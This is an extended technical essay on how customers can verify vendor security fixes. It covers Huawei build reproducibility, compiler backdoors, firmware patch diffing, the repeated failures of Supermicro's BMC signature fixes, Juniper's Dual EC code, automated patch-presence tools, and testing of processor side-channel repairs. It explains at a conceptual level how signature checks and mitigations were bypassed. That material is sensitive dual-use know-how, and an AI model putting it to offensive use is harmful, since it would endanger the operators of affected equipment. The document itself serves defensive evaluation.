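*They don't care about this* contrasts a bit-for-bit match with semantic reproducibility, which requires only that the two binaries behave the same way. A bit-for-bit match is the stricter standard, and once it exists, anyone with the source and the tools can easily check it by repeating the build and comparing two hashes.

Britain aimed for binary equivalence. The HCSEC Oversight Board defined this as meaning that the centre could build a product from source into a binary equivalent, though not necessarily identical, to Huawei's general release. The NCSC expected any differences to be easy to explain.

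This was a sensible concession to an old and complicated product line, but it makes the result depend on the reviewers' judgement. They have to decide whether each difference is harmless, and do it again for the next release. A reviewer with two differences to explain will examine both closely, but one with 20,000 will sort them into types and sample each type, and could easily miss one bad bit among thousands of timestamps and file paths. A vendor that wanted to hide a change would therefore benefit from a build that produces many differences.

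### The attempts on Huawei's products

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes binary equivalence as very challenging, given the complexity of Huawei's builds, but says the centre's initial work showed promise. An earlier attempt in 2011, for which the centre had only part of the source code, had failed. In December 2016 Huawei committed to supplying full source code and build environments, and to delivering binary equivalence across all its products.

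Huawei's engineers then took over more of the manual work, leaving the centre to verify the results. They soon found that Huawei could not reliably repeat its builds. An analysis of four products from different parts of the company found the same failure in each. After what the HCSEC Oversight Board called significant effort from all sides, one of the four, a piece of broadband equipment, could be built repeatably from source to the released version. The Board expected the other three to follow in the first half of 2018 and every remaining product by mid-2020.

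That timetable slipped quickly. British operators could not deploy the verified version because their networks could not meet its dependencies. This one successful verification therefore showed that the method could work, but it provided no assurance about any equipment in use. Huawei delivered binaries marked as general releases for the other three products (a 4G base station, a mobile core network product and an optical transmission product), but the centre had not finished validating them at the end of 2018.

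The centre looked for the reasons and found basic disorder in the build environments:

- The virtual machines (simulated computers) that Huawei used for building were not clean at the start. Many contained stray source code and leftovers from previous builds.
- Engineers had installed some tools several times over, or in places that did not need them. Many tools were long out of support.
- Some compilers gave varying output, or optimised code differently depending on settings of the machine.
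- Components with the same version number contained significant differences, and some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.

If a build script finds a compiled component left over from an earlier version, it may use that component instead of compiling the source. The rebuilt binary could then match the shipped one even though nobody had compiled the reviewed code. The Board does not report that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason for a reviewer to build on a clean machine and to be wary of a ready-made environment from the vendor.

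In the same report, the HCSEC Oversight Board doubted that the programme was worth continuing in that form. The centre and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to re-engineer its build process from scratch. Yet by the end of 2019, after Huawei simplified the process for particular products, the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds. The Board said this gave confidence that the centre had inspected the specific products in British networks. Eight builds was still a small number compared with the number of products the centre evaluated that year.

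During 2020 Huawei again met the standard for eight builds, which the HCSEC Oversight Board said was in line with expectations. The Board does not make clear whether these were in addition to the earlier eight. Huawei had also promised equivalence for every official release of the carrier products it sold into Britain from December 2020. The public reports end too early to show whether it kept that promise.

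### Why the NCSC objected to a special project

The NCSC welcomed the eight builds but had no confidence that Huawei could sustain them. Binary equivalence was still "a bespoke project" for Britain, whereas the NCSC wanted automated builds to produce it routinely. The NCSC argued that in a well-run company, ordinary engineering links source to binary as a side effect.

The objection matters especially for security fixes, because every patch creates a new binary that must be matched to its source code again. Huawei's patches often changed a large share of the product. If each match takes months of special effort, the verified version will usually be an old one, and customers who install the latest fix will be running a binary that nobody has matched to its source code.

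A vendor that cannot repeat its builds gives customers reason to doubt its fixes, even if no reviewer tries to match the source code to the shipped software. The NCSC had limited confidence that Huawei knew what any given build contained or could trace a fault to its true cause. It also found it hard to be confident that Huawei had fixed a vulnerability in one build after it was found in another. A large customer could learn something similar, without seeing any source code, by asking to watch the vendor rebuild last year's release.

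### When the compiler is the problem

A perfect rebuild reproduces any mistake in the source. It also depends on the compiler, which both sides normally share.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed how a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. An attacker alters the compiler's source so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone reading that source could spot the change, so the attacker also makes the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker compiles the altered compiler, then deletes the alterations from its source. The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but every login program built with that compiler still accepts the secret password. A reviewer who rebuilds the product with the same compiler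 will get an exact match that includes the password.

David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, checks the suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, B, from an unrelated maker. The tester first confirms that A produces an exact copy of itself when given its own source. Next, the tester compiles A's source with B. The result, A1, should do the same job as A, although its bytes differ because B translates code differently. Finally, the tester uses A1 to compile A's source again, producing A2.

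If nobody has tampered with A, then A and A1 behave the same way and translate the same source identically, so A2 will match A byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's alterations, A2 will lack them and the files will differ. The test misses the attack only if B contains a matching trap. The test also requires A's source and a compiler that gives the same output every time, and some of Huawei's compilers did not.

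Another approach is to start with as few ready-made binaries as possible and build every later tool from source. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes these "bootstrappable builds" as a way to close the gap that reproducible builds leave. For most buyers, though, a rigged compiler is probably a minor worry, because a vendor that wanted a weakness in its product could much more easily plant an ordinary-looking coding mistake in the source.

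Rebuilding also checks only the software. A matching binary is no evidence about the circuits or microcode of the processor it runs on, and a buyer cannot check a chip by recompiling it.

### Rebuilding firmware in 2025 and 2026

Reproducible builds are well established in open-source software. Members of Debian, a free operating system, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015, and *Reproducibility is Not Enough* reports high success rates for Debian and Nix, another large software collection. But a reproducible build protects users only if somebody independent repeats it, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that very few independent verifiers exist.

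F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android software, has run a server since 2018 that rebuilds published apps and posts the date, outcome and any errors for each. The server can skip apps that take too many resources to build, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). A public log of binaries can also be a simple, permanent list of the hashes of all official releases. If the hash of a device's firmware is missing from the list, the customer has reason to suspect a special version. The list does not show what the firmware contains, so it can supplement a rebuild but cannot replace one.

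Evidence of similar rebuilding or logging is scarce for server firmware, which is harder to check. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* distinguishes a reproducible build from a verifiable one, in which an outsider who starts with only the published binary can recover enough information to rebuild it. Firmware buyers usually start with only the binary, and the source and build settings are secret. *Kettle* (2026) adds that many commercial builds are not repeatable, and that a single unrepeatable component breaks the guarantee for the whole build. It proposes attested builds, which provide signed evidence of how a binary came from its source. The buyer then relies on the system that produced the evidence instead of repeating the build.

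AMD has gone further than most chip makers in opening its firmware. In August 2023, it announced that it had published the source code for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), a feature that encrypts a cloud customer's data in memory to protect it from others on the same server, including the server's operator (AMD, 2023). Under the licence, anyone who wants "to assess" the code for fourth-generation EPYC server processors can do so, but AMD accepts no contributions.

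AMD's public repository lets customers read firmware source code without visiting a supervised room, but it is harder for them to match that code to the firmware on their processors. In 2024, AMD labelled the repository's contents as the source of one firmware version, 1.55.25. A customer checking a fix in a later version would need that version's source. According to informal accounts, the published files also have gaps and do not build. If so, an outsider cannot confirm the match even for 1.55.25.

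## Examining a patch without its source code

A buyer who cannot rebuild a vendor's firmware can still examine it, because customers need the binary to install the update. Anyone with the versions from before and after a fix can compare them and work out what the vendor changed. Attackers do this too, to find flaws they can use against customers who haven't updated yet.

### Comparing the old and new firmware

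The comparison usually goes like this:

1. Obtain both versions. The examiner downloads the last vulnerable release and the first fixed one for the same model. If the vendor issued other releases in between, unrelated changes will clutter the result.
2. Unpack them. A firmware image usually holds a bootloader (the first program to run), the kernel at the centre of the operating system, and a compressed collection of files. The examiner extracts everything and discards the files whose hashes match.
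3. Pair up the functions. A function is a block of code that does one job. Shipped binaries usually lack the functions' names, so a comparison tool matches them by features that tend to survive compilation, such as the text they use, unusual constants and the other functions they call.
4. Isolate what changed. Most pairs are identical, and some differ only because the compiler arranged the instructions differently. In the rest, the examiner looks for new limits, comparisons and error exits, and for anything the vendor took out.
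5. Judge the change. The examiner works out what an attacker could do in the old version, then asks whether the new code removes the cause or only blocks the reported route to it.

Functions that a patch leaves unchanged can also be evidence that a defect remains. In the hypothetical BMC example, the maker corrects the length check in the login routine. Comparing the firmware before and after the patch shows the new check in that routine and no change to the password-reset routine. The examiner opens the password-reset routine, finds no length check, and knows without source code that the maker's claim to have removed the defect is false.

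Software does much of the first four steps. The fifth depends on the examiner understanding the product's design, and it can be very easy or very hard. Supermicro's January 2025 update included examples of both. It addressed three flaws that researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA had found, and Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) examines all three fixes. Two of the flaws were missing size checks, which Supermicro added. The third, CVE-2024-10237, was a mistake in the design of the update process, and Supermicro needed three attempts to correct it.

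### How the Supermicro repairs failed

Supermicro signs its BMC firmware so that the BMC can reject firmware that someone else has written or altered. When an administrator uploads an image, the BMC reads a table listing the image's regions, such as the bootloader and the kernel. In the older of two designs, the table also marks which regions the signature covers. The BMC joins those regions end to end, hashes the result, and uses Supermicro's public key to check the hash against the signature.

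The table comes from the uploaded image, so whoever supplies the image can influence which parts of it the BMC checks. An attacker can exploit this by leaving the genuine content somewhere in the file where it does nothing, supplying a table that points to it, and putting malicious code where the BMC will run it. The signature is still valid because the BMC calculates the hash from the genuine content.

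To remove the cause, Supermicro had to make sure the signature covered the table the BMC read. Its first two repairs restricted what a forged table could contain, but a forged table could still meet those restrictions.

The January 2025 repair accepted regions only at approved positions and counted only approved regions as signed. Together, these checks stopped the original attack, which had moved genuine regions to unapproved positions. But the BMC still searched the image for a table and used the first one it found. As Ivanov explains, Binarly put a forged table ahead of the real one, used only approved names and positions, and replaced the bootloader, a bypass that became CVE-2025-7937.

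Binarly also examined a board with a newer design, in which the table has a fixed position and every region it lists counts as signed. An attacker could still edit the table in place, and this flaw became CVE-2025-6198. According to Supermicro's documentation, the board had a root of trust, a hardware-backed feature meant to stop unauthorised firmware from running. Ivanov found that this feature checked only the bootloader at start-up, so Binarly's altered kernel still ran.

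Another known problem with the newer board was that it used test keys to check parts of the firmware at start-up. When Binarly raised this, Supermicro replied in part that other code checked the image with production keys. But CVE-2025-6198 let an attacker bypass that check. A vendor may be right that a second safeguard makes a flaw harmless, but an examiner should test that safeguard before accepting the argument.

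In September 2025 Supermicro released similar repairs for both designs. The table now had to be at a fixed position and list a region that included that position. Supermicro apparently wanted the table to cover itself. But the new code did not check that the listed region covered the whole table, so a region of a single byte was enough to pass. Ivanov reports that, in the older design, Supermicro also removed the checks it had added in January. An examiner who looked only for new code would have missed that removal. Binarly bypassed both repairs, and the bypasses were assigned CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

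The January 2026 repair for the older design finally connects the two tables. It requires the region that the BMC reads as the table to be the same one that the signature covers, at its full size, so any change to that region alters the hash. In the newer design, the BMC now accepts only two starting positions for the regions in the table, so an attacker cannot rearrange the important ones.

Ivanov reviewed the new code on one board of each design and concluded that the repairs work, with two reservations. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, so its old, vulnerable firmware still has a valid signature. The BMC rejects that firmware only because its regions are in positions that the new rules forbid. On the newer board, Supermicro had also moved the decisive check from a protected environment into the BMC's ordinary software, where an attacker who already controls the BMC could bypass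 it.

At least one Supermicro board had avoided the original mistake. In July 2025 Binarly described a model whose firmware used a built-in list of regions and ignored any list in the uploaded image. It is unclear why Supermicro did not use that design for the others.

### Binarly's account and Supermicro's

Binarly sells software for analysing firmware, and its articles about Supermicro promote that software. It benefits from publicity when a patch fails, so a buyer has reason to read Supermicro's account too. The companies agree on the main facts. Supermicro confirmed the bypasses and credited Binarly with finding them. Binarly also released demonstration images that other researchers can examine. According to Binarly's disclosure record, it reported the last two bypasses on 16 October 2025, 29 days after Supermicro announced the fixes they defeated. Supermicro confirmed them within eight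 days.

Supermicro's September 2025 advisory accurately explains that a forged table could redirect the BMC to an unsigned part of the image. The January 2026 advisory refers more vaguely to a vulnerability in the "firmware authentication design". Neither mentions that an earlier fix had failed, so a customer who read only the advisories would have no reason to trust the third fix less than the first.

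The two companies also give different version numbers for the September fix. For the older board that Binarly studied, Supermicro lists version 01.07.03, whereas Ivanov gives 01.07.09. Perhaps Supermicro listed the first version with the change and Binarly examined a later public release. A customer who wants to repeat the comparison has to resolve such discrepancies first.

The flaw is serious, and Binarly emphasizes that it allows complete compromise of the server. But an attacker needs administrator rights, as Supermicro's severity score assumes, or has to trick an administrator into installing the image. Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use. The finding that the last repairs work is good evidence because it comes from the company that broke the earlier ones, but it covers only two of the affected models.

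### What Juniper's 2015 fix left in place

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. It released an emergency update but did not publish the code. Juniper said that one change gave an attacker administrator access, and that another could let a skilled attacker decrypt traffic on virtual private networks (encrypted links between sites).

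Outside researchers compared the firmware from before and after the update and soon found that the first change was a master password disguised as ordinary debugging text. The second took longer to understand. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed its history from successive ScreenOS releases in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016).

Encryption depends on random numbers that an outsider cannot predict. ScreenOS produced them with Dual EC, a standard method that relies on a fixed constant. Whoever chooses the constant can keep a secret that makes the output predictable. Juniper had said that this known hazard did not matter, because ScreenOS used Juniper's own constant and passed the output through a second generator. The researchers found that a programming mistake made ScreenOS skip the second generator and send out raw Dual EC output. In 2012 somebody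 had replaced Juniper's constant, and anyone who held the secret that matched the new constant could then decrypt the traffic.

The December update restored Juniper's earlier constant but kept Dual EC and the mistake that disabled the second generator. Juniper had removed the unauthorised code, as it claimed, but the weakness that had made the intruder's change so useful was still there. Anyone who held a secret matching Juniper's own constant could still read the traffic, and researchers could not tell from the firmware whether anyone did. In January 2016, after researchers had publicised these findings, Juniper said it would replace both generators.

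### Automated patch presence tests

An analyst may need days or weeks to understand one repair, and a large organisation may have thousands of binaries. A patch presence test automates the narrower job of deciding whether a binary contains a particular patch. It is most useful for open-source components, because many vendors copy them into their products and update the copies at different times. The test can find problems like the outdated copies of OpenSSL in Huawei's base station.

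Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PS3*, describe a test that works from a public patch and the project's source code:

1. Prepare references. The tester compiles the project as it was just before the patch and just after it.
2. Extract signatures. The software steps through the affected function with symbols in place of actual values, and records what the changed lines do: the conditions they test, the functions they call and the values they store. (A signature here is a description of behaviour. It has nothing to do with the digital signature on a firmware file.)
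3. Match. The software analyses the function in the product's binary in the same way and looks for the same effects.
4. Give a verdict. It reports "patched" only if every changed part of the function resembles the fixed reference more than the vulnerable one. A tie counts as vulnerable.

The matching has to allow for differences between compilers. One patch to the video program FFmpeg rejects frames less than 3 units wide or high. A compiler may turn "less than 3" into "2 or less", which is equivalent for whole numbers but produces different instructions. PS3 uses a theorem prover, a program that checks logical statements, to show that the two conditions are the same.

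Zhan and colleagues tested their own tool, PS3, on 3,631 combinations of a known flaw and a binary, drawn from four open-source projects. It identified 97% of the vulnerable binaries, and 18% of its warnings were false. But the researchers gave PS3 the location of the affected function and excluded binaries in which the compiler had merged that function into another. People examining real firmware rarely know where the function is or whether it has been merged.

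Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained 1-Day Vulnerability Detection in Binaries via Patch Code Localization*, found that 17.7% of the vulnerable functions they studied already contained code resembling the patch. For instance, an OpenSSL patch may add a check that the same function already performs elsewhere. PS3 was right in 44% of these harder cases. Their own system, PLocator, which also looks at the code around the suspected patch, was right in 88%.

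*A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SyLares, one of two systems from 2026 that use large language models. SyLares avoids compiling reference versions. A language model translates the patch and the product's code into logical formulas, and a solver then checks whether they agree. The solver reached a conclusion in all 4,480 test cases, but its conclusions can be wrong because it analyzes only the translation, and the model sometimes translates incorrectly.

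In *Locate, Then Reason*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present PatchAlign, which searches the whole binary for the relevant code and then uses a language model to compare it with both references. They tested it on 496 binaries, half of them vulnerable. They also retested PS3, whose accuracy fell to 70%. In more than a quarter of the binaries, the function PS3 needed had no name of its own, mostly because the compiler had merged it into another function.

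These studies report their errors in incompatible ways. PS3 and SyLares both have a published precision of 0.82, but this means that 18% of "vulnerable" verdicts were wrong for PS3 and 18% of "patched" verdicts were wrong for SyLares, which is much worse for a buyer. The table puts the results on one basis, with some figures calculated from the published ones. The SyLares row gives its best overall result, for one combination of processor and compiler.

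| Test | Vulnerable code it failed to flag | Patched code it flagged as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| PS3, tested by Zhan and colleagues | 3% | About 20% |
| PS3, retested by Wang and colleagues | 28% | 32% |
| PLocator, tested by Dong and colleagues | 12% | 16% |
| SyLares, tested by Li and colleagues | About 18% | 16% |
| PatchAlign, tested by Wang and colleagues | 4% | 2% |

The first column matters more. After a false alarm, an analyst takes a second look, or the buyer asks the vendor a question that is easy to answer. After a false "patched" verdict, the buyer stops looking, and the equipment remains vulnerable to an attack that is already public. PS3 and PatchAlign therefore classify uncertain cases as vulnerable.

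PatchAlign missed nine of the 248 vulnerable binaries. In all nine cases, it failed to find the relevant code and reported the binary as unaffected. In the 468 cases where it found the code and gave a definite result, the result was always correct. A buyer who treated "code not found" as "unknown" would have avoided all nine errors but would have had to examine 20 binaries by hand.

The benchmarks also contain far more vulnerable code than a typical buyer might have. In a collection of 1,000 binaries of which 100 are vulnerable, PatchAlign's error rates would produce about 18 false alarms and four missed flaws. That is accurate enough for deciding where to look first, but probably not for certifying a critical system.

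Results on firmware may be worse than these. The researchers compiled most of their test binaries themselves, from a handful of well-known open-source programs. PatchAlign supports only the type of processor found in ordinary PCs and servers, while many BMCs use ARM processors. Li and colleagues report that 30% of SyLares's "patched" verdicts on ARM binaries were wrong.

### Presence and sufficiency

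Even a perfect patch presence test cannot show that the patch works. Such a test, run on Supermicro's firmware in the spring of 2025, would have correctly reported that the January repair was present, but Binarly could still have replaced the bootloader. Of the seven claims, these tests provide evidence about coverage and, if the buyer takes the binary from a device in service, about installation. They provide no evidence about diagnosis or variants.

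Most of them also need a public patch to look for, and vendors rarely publish one for their own code. Without one, someone must first compare the old and new firmware by hand, and can then write a detection rule from the result. Binarly did this for the flaws that Supermicro patched in January 2025, then scanned its collection of Supermicro firmware and identified hundreds of affected products.

Some patches change so little that they are very hard to detect. Dong and colleagues describe a 2014 OpenSSL fix that added a single value assignment. Their system generated identical signatures for the vulnerable and fixed versions, so it could not tell them apart.

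### When the examiner cannot read the binary

To compare patched firmware with the vulnerable version, a buyer needs a copy of both. Vendors sometimes withdraw the vulnerable version when they release the fix, which prevents customers from installing it by mistake but also makes it unavailable for comparison. A buyer can easily avoid this problem by keeping a copy of every release it installs.

Licences can be a bigger obstacle, since many forbid reverse engineering, and the law on it varies. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Top System* (2021) that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors in it, but this may not cover a buyer who only wants to check the vendor's correction. A large customer would do better to negotiate explicit permission before signing the purchase contract, while it still has some leverage.

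Encryption can prevent an examiner from analyzing a patch. If the vendor encrypts its firmware files, comparing two of them shows only that they differ. An examiner can sometimes read the decrypted program from a memory chip on the board, but this takes equipment and skill and may damage the device. Reading decrypted microcode is usually impossible, because the processor decrypts and checks the update internally.

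Many AMD processors had a hidden flaw that allowed them to accept microcode AMD had not written. Security researchers at Google disclosed the flaw in February 2025 and called it EntrySign. To check the signature on an update, the processor calculates a hash of the file. AMD had used AES-CMAC for this step, a function that is secure only while its key stays secret. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different file with the same hash, and the signature will then appear valid for that file too.

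The researchers recovered the key from an early AMD Zen processor and recognised it as an example key printed in a NIST publication. AMD had used it in several generations of processors since 2017. To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers loaded microcode that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

The attack requires administrator control of the machine. This limits the danger on an ordinary computer, where an attacker with that control can already do almost anything. The attack is more serious for AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which is supposed to keep out the server's operator, who has that control.

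Throughout those years, AMD could truthfully say that its processors accepted only signed microcode. A reviewer who could read the signature-checking routine would have had a good chance of spotting a published example key, but customers could not see it. AMD's repair, which replaces the faulty hash function, is a microcode update, so customers cannot easily read that either. They can try to load a forged update and see whether the processor rejects it. Experiments on working chips have exposed failed processor fixes before.

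## Testing a fix from the outside

A tester who has only the finished device can still check a fix by attacking the device. This may be the only check available for a processor, because customers usually can't read its microcode. How strongly a failed attack suggests that the fix works depends on what the tester tried and whether the same attack worked before the repair.

### The order of the tests

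Outside testing works best in a fixed order. For the invented BMC with the missing length check, it would go like this:

1. Reproduce the original attack on an unpatched device. The tester sends a 200-byte user name to a server with last year's firmware and takes control of its BMC.
2. Repeat the attack on a patched device. The board model, the settings and the request stay the same, so the firmware is the only difference.
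3. Vary the attack. The tester sends names of 64, 65 and 65,536 bytes, states a length of −1, and states lengths that don't match the name.
4. Test nearby functions and configurations. The tester tries over-long input in the password-reset and file-upload routines, and repeats everything on the other boards and settings that the buyer uses.
5. Check for lost function or speed. Users with 64-byte names should still be able to log in, and logins should take no longer than before. Administrators may switch off a repair that slows their equipment badly.

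If an attack has never succeeded on an unpatched device, its failure on a patched one is no evidence about the patch. The attack could have failed for other reasons, such as a mistake by the tester, a network filter that dropped the request, or a board that never had the defect. Testers may be tempted to skip the test on an unpatched device, especially if the vendor has sent them only a patched one.

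A test of Intel's Ice Lake processors shows how to do this well. In 2019 researchers disclosed a group of flaws called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), which let one program read fragments of another program's data from a processor's internal buffers. Intel said Ice Lake was unaffected. Moghimi (2020), in *Data Sampling on MDS-resistant 10th Generation Intel Core (Ice Lake)*, checked this claim by loading 11 successive microcode versions onto one chip and running an attack for two minutes on each. The chip leaked between 530 and 755 bytes per second with the seven oldest versions and nothing with the four newest. The absence of leaks is convincing because the same attack had worked on the same chip with the older versions.

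Those rates depended on one extra instruction that changed the state of the processor's cache, its small, fast memory. Without that instruction, the attack leaked between 0.08 and 1.58 bytes per second. At the lowest rate, it leaked one byte about every 12 seconds, so a tester who watched for five seconds would probably have seen nothing and declared a vulnerable chip safe.

Intel told Moghimi that it had not carried its MDS protection over to Ice Lake correctly, and that microcode from late November 2019, four months before he reported the problem, had fixed it. Intel's public list still described the chips as unaffected, and early chips also reported to software that they were immune.

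### How much a clean run proves

Some attacks give the same result every time. The hypothetical BMC either rejects a 200-byte name or it doesn't, so a tester learns little by sending the name 300 times. Attacks on processors usually depend partly on chance, so the number of attempts matters when testing fixes for them.

Suppose that each attempt on the patched device succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the repair's failure rate:

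p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

After 300 clean trials, the attack could still plausibly work one time in a hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try. At a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, which may take less than a second on a processor. To rule out an attack that works once in a million attempts, the tester needs about three million clean trials. That is practical if each attempt is very fast, but not if each takes an hour.

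The trials must also be independent. If a leak appears only with certain memory layouts, and the computer picks a layout when it starts, 300 attempts without a restart are closer to one trial than to 300.

More fundamentally, the bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. An attacker looks for a variant that works rather than picking one at random, and no number of clean trials with the old attack puts a bound on his chance of finding one.

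### A barrier that stopped three attacks out of four

When a program reaches a branch, a point where it can continue in several places, a modern processor saves time by predicting the destination and starting work there. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker makes the processor predict the wrong destination, so that the victim program briefly runs code the attacker chose. The attacker then recovers secrets from the traces left in the cache.

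Intel and AMD processors have a command, the indirect branch predictor barrier, meant to cancel earlier predictions before another program runs. Intel's specification covered both jumps and returns, the branches at the end of a function. Wikner and Razavi reported in *Breaking the Barrier* (2025) that the barrier did not fully work on some Intel chips.

*Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes the basic test. Wikner planted a false prediction, triggered the barrier, ran the victim branch and checked whether it had followed the false prediction. He did this for jumps and returns, and for predictions that the processor based either on the path leading to the branch or on the branch's address alone. He ran each version for 1,000 rounds, with and without the barrier.

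| Branch | Basis of the prediction | Hits without the barrier | Hits with the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Path | 1,000 | 0 |
| Return | Path | 979 | 0 |
| Jump | Address | 930 | 0 |
| Return | Address | 324 | 155 |

All four versions worked without the barrier, so the lack of any successes for three of them with the barrier is good evidence that it stopped those three. A tester who had run only those three would have had 3,000 trials without a success and an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate, while the fourth version was succeeding in 15.5% of rounds despite the barrier. The fourth also had the weakest signal without the barrier, so a tester short of time might well have dropped it in favour of the three that worked almost every time.

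Wikner traced the fault to a microcode bug and used it to leak a password hash, a scrambled form of a password, from a program that checks administrators' logins. The attack was extremely slow. Few ordinary programs used the barrier, so most lost no protection. The bug mattered more for software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one server, since some of that software triggers the barrier whenever it switches between them. Intel corrected the microcode in 2024.

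AMD's barrier did not cancel predictions for returns on some older chips, according to a summary of the research by sktt (2024), also titled *Breaking the Barrier*. AMD had defined the barrier that way, but Linux relied on it to defend against attacks that used returns. A tester who checked those chips only against AMD's definition could have passed them, even though an attacker could still read protected memory.

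### Intel's repairs for data sampling

The longest public record of repeated outside tests concerns Intel's MDS fixes. VUSec, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reported MDS flaws to Intel in September 2018 and supplied several demonstration attacks. Intel's main fix was a microcode update that made an existing instruction clear the affected buffers.

According to VUSec's *MDS* (2019), the group found the new microcode online on 10 May 2019, four days before the public announcement, tested it the same day and still saw leaks. In *Addendum 1 to RIDL*, Van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues (2019) explain that on several processors the changed instruction cleared the buffers by filling them with old data, which could also be secret. Intel said the bug affected only one family of desktop and laptop chips.

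The group also had an attack, TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA), that the May fixes did not address. It used TSX, an Intel feature that lets a program carry out a series of memory operations as a unit or abandon them all. When the processor abandoned the series, it could leak data from the same buffers. The attack worked even on new Cascade Lake server processors, which Intel had described as not vulnerable to MDS.

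On 25 October 2019 VUSec tested Intel's latest microcode and found leaks again, using demonstrations Intel had received in May. Intel issued another set of updates in November, but *Addendum 2 to RIDL* (van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues, 2020) reports that two routes remained open. One needed only a one-line change to a demonstration Intel already had.

Meanwhile, the attacks got faster. VUSec's first demonstration took 24 hours to extract the administrator's password hash. One student used TAA to reduce that to 30 seconds, and another later cut it to four seconds.

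Intel and VUSec disagreed about whether TAA showed that the earlier repair had failed. Intel (2019) gave TAA its own CVE number because TAA used a new mechanism, and said the earlier MDS microcode already helped against it. VUSec replied that its original submission had included TAA. According to VUSec, Intel admitted in July 2019 that its security team had missed the TAA demonstrations, although it had paid a reward for the submission. If that is right, VUSec's argument is stronger, because Intel announced a repair without running all the attacks it had received. A buyer can guard against this without seeing source code by asking the vendor for a record of every reported attack and its result on the patched product.

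VUSec also accused Intel of blocking individual demonstration attacks without looking for the underlying cause. The group was a party to the dispute, and outsiders can't check its account of private correspondence. But it published its test suite in November 2019, so anyone with an affected processor could repeat the measurements. Intel had also helped fund the group's work, which makes bias against the company somewhat less likely.

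Even the fix for TAA had a gap. According to Vulners' *RH:CVE-2019-19338*, a copy of a notice from the software company Red Hat, some Cascade Lake servers reported to their virtual machines that the processor was immune to MDS, so the virtual machines skipped the buffer clearing that also protected against TAA. A tester who ran the attack only outside the virtual machines could have missed the problem.

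### Processor fixes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept finding ways around fixes for Spectre. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Branch Privilege Injection, which exploits a delay in how Intel processors update their branch predictions. The delay let an attacker plant predictions for the operating system's kernel, despite hardware meant to keep the kernel's predictions separate from those of user programs.

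Intel gave the researchers its corrected microcode to test on one generation of chips. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* quotes their finding that the update "stops our primitives", meaning the basic steps they had used to detect the flaw. They also measured a slowdown of up to 2.7%. Software alternatives slowed performance by between 1.6% and 8.3%, depending on the chip. This is a favourable result from people who had a working attack, but it covers only their own steps on one generation.

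A fix can also work as its designers intended and still be insufficient. Many Spectre defences keep one program's predictions separate from another's. VUSec's *Training Solo* describes attacks in which the victim's own code creates the false prediction. These attacks work even if the separation is perfect, so testing the separation would not reveal them.

In *TONTOU* (2026), Trujillo and Yan found a similar gap and listed AMD's successive defences against false predictions. AMD first recommended a short delay before certain branches, which was not enough. It then adopted a technique that Google had devised for Intel chips, but researchers broke that too. Another attack defeated its replacement. The current defence, saferet, puts a safe prediction in place immediately before each return in the kernel.

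The processor runs a few more instructions between that step and the return. Trujillo and Yan used a timer to interrupt the kernel in that gap. While the processor dealt with the interrupt, they planted a new false prediction, which the return then followed. On AMD's Zen 2 processors, with the current defences switched on, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. Their program took 18 minutes to find the file that holds the administrator's password hash and succeeded in five of ten attempts, so a tester who tried only once could easily have missed the flaw.

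AMD and Intel both confirmed the behaviour. AMD said it planned to fix it in the Linux kernel. Intel said that practical attacks depend on many factors and that its existing guidance already covered this type of attack. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts. They caused false predictions in the kernel on Intel chips but demonstrated a complete data leak only on AMD's, so Intel may be right about the practical risk. Intel does not think a fix is necessary, which matters to a customer who asks whether it has fixed the problem.

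### A repair that passed

A trusted platform module (TPM) stores secret keys and uses them to sign data without revealing them to the rest of the computer. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) tested TPMs from several makers, including an STMicroelectronics chip that a laboratory had certified as resistant to timing attacks.

Each signature uses a new random number, which must stay secret. The STMicroelectronics chip skipped any zero bits at the start of this number, so it signed faster when there were more of them. The researchers timed about 40,000 signatures, which took 80 minutes, and kept the 35 fastest. They could assume that the random numbers used for these 35 began with at least eight zero bits, which was enough to calculate the secret key.

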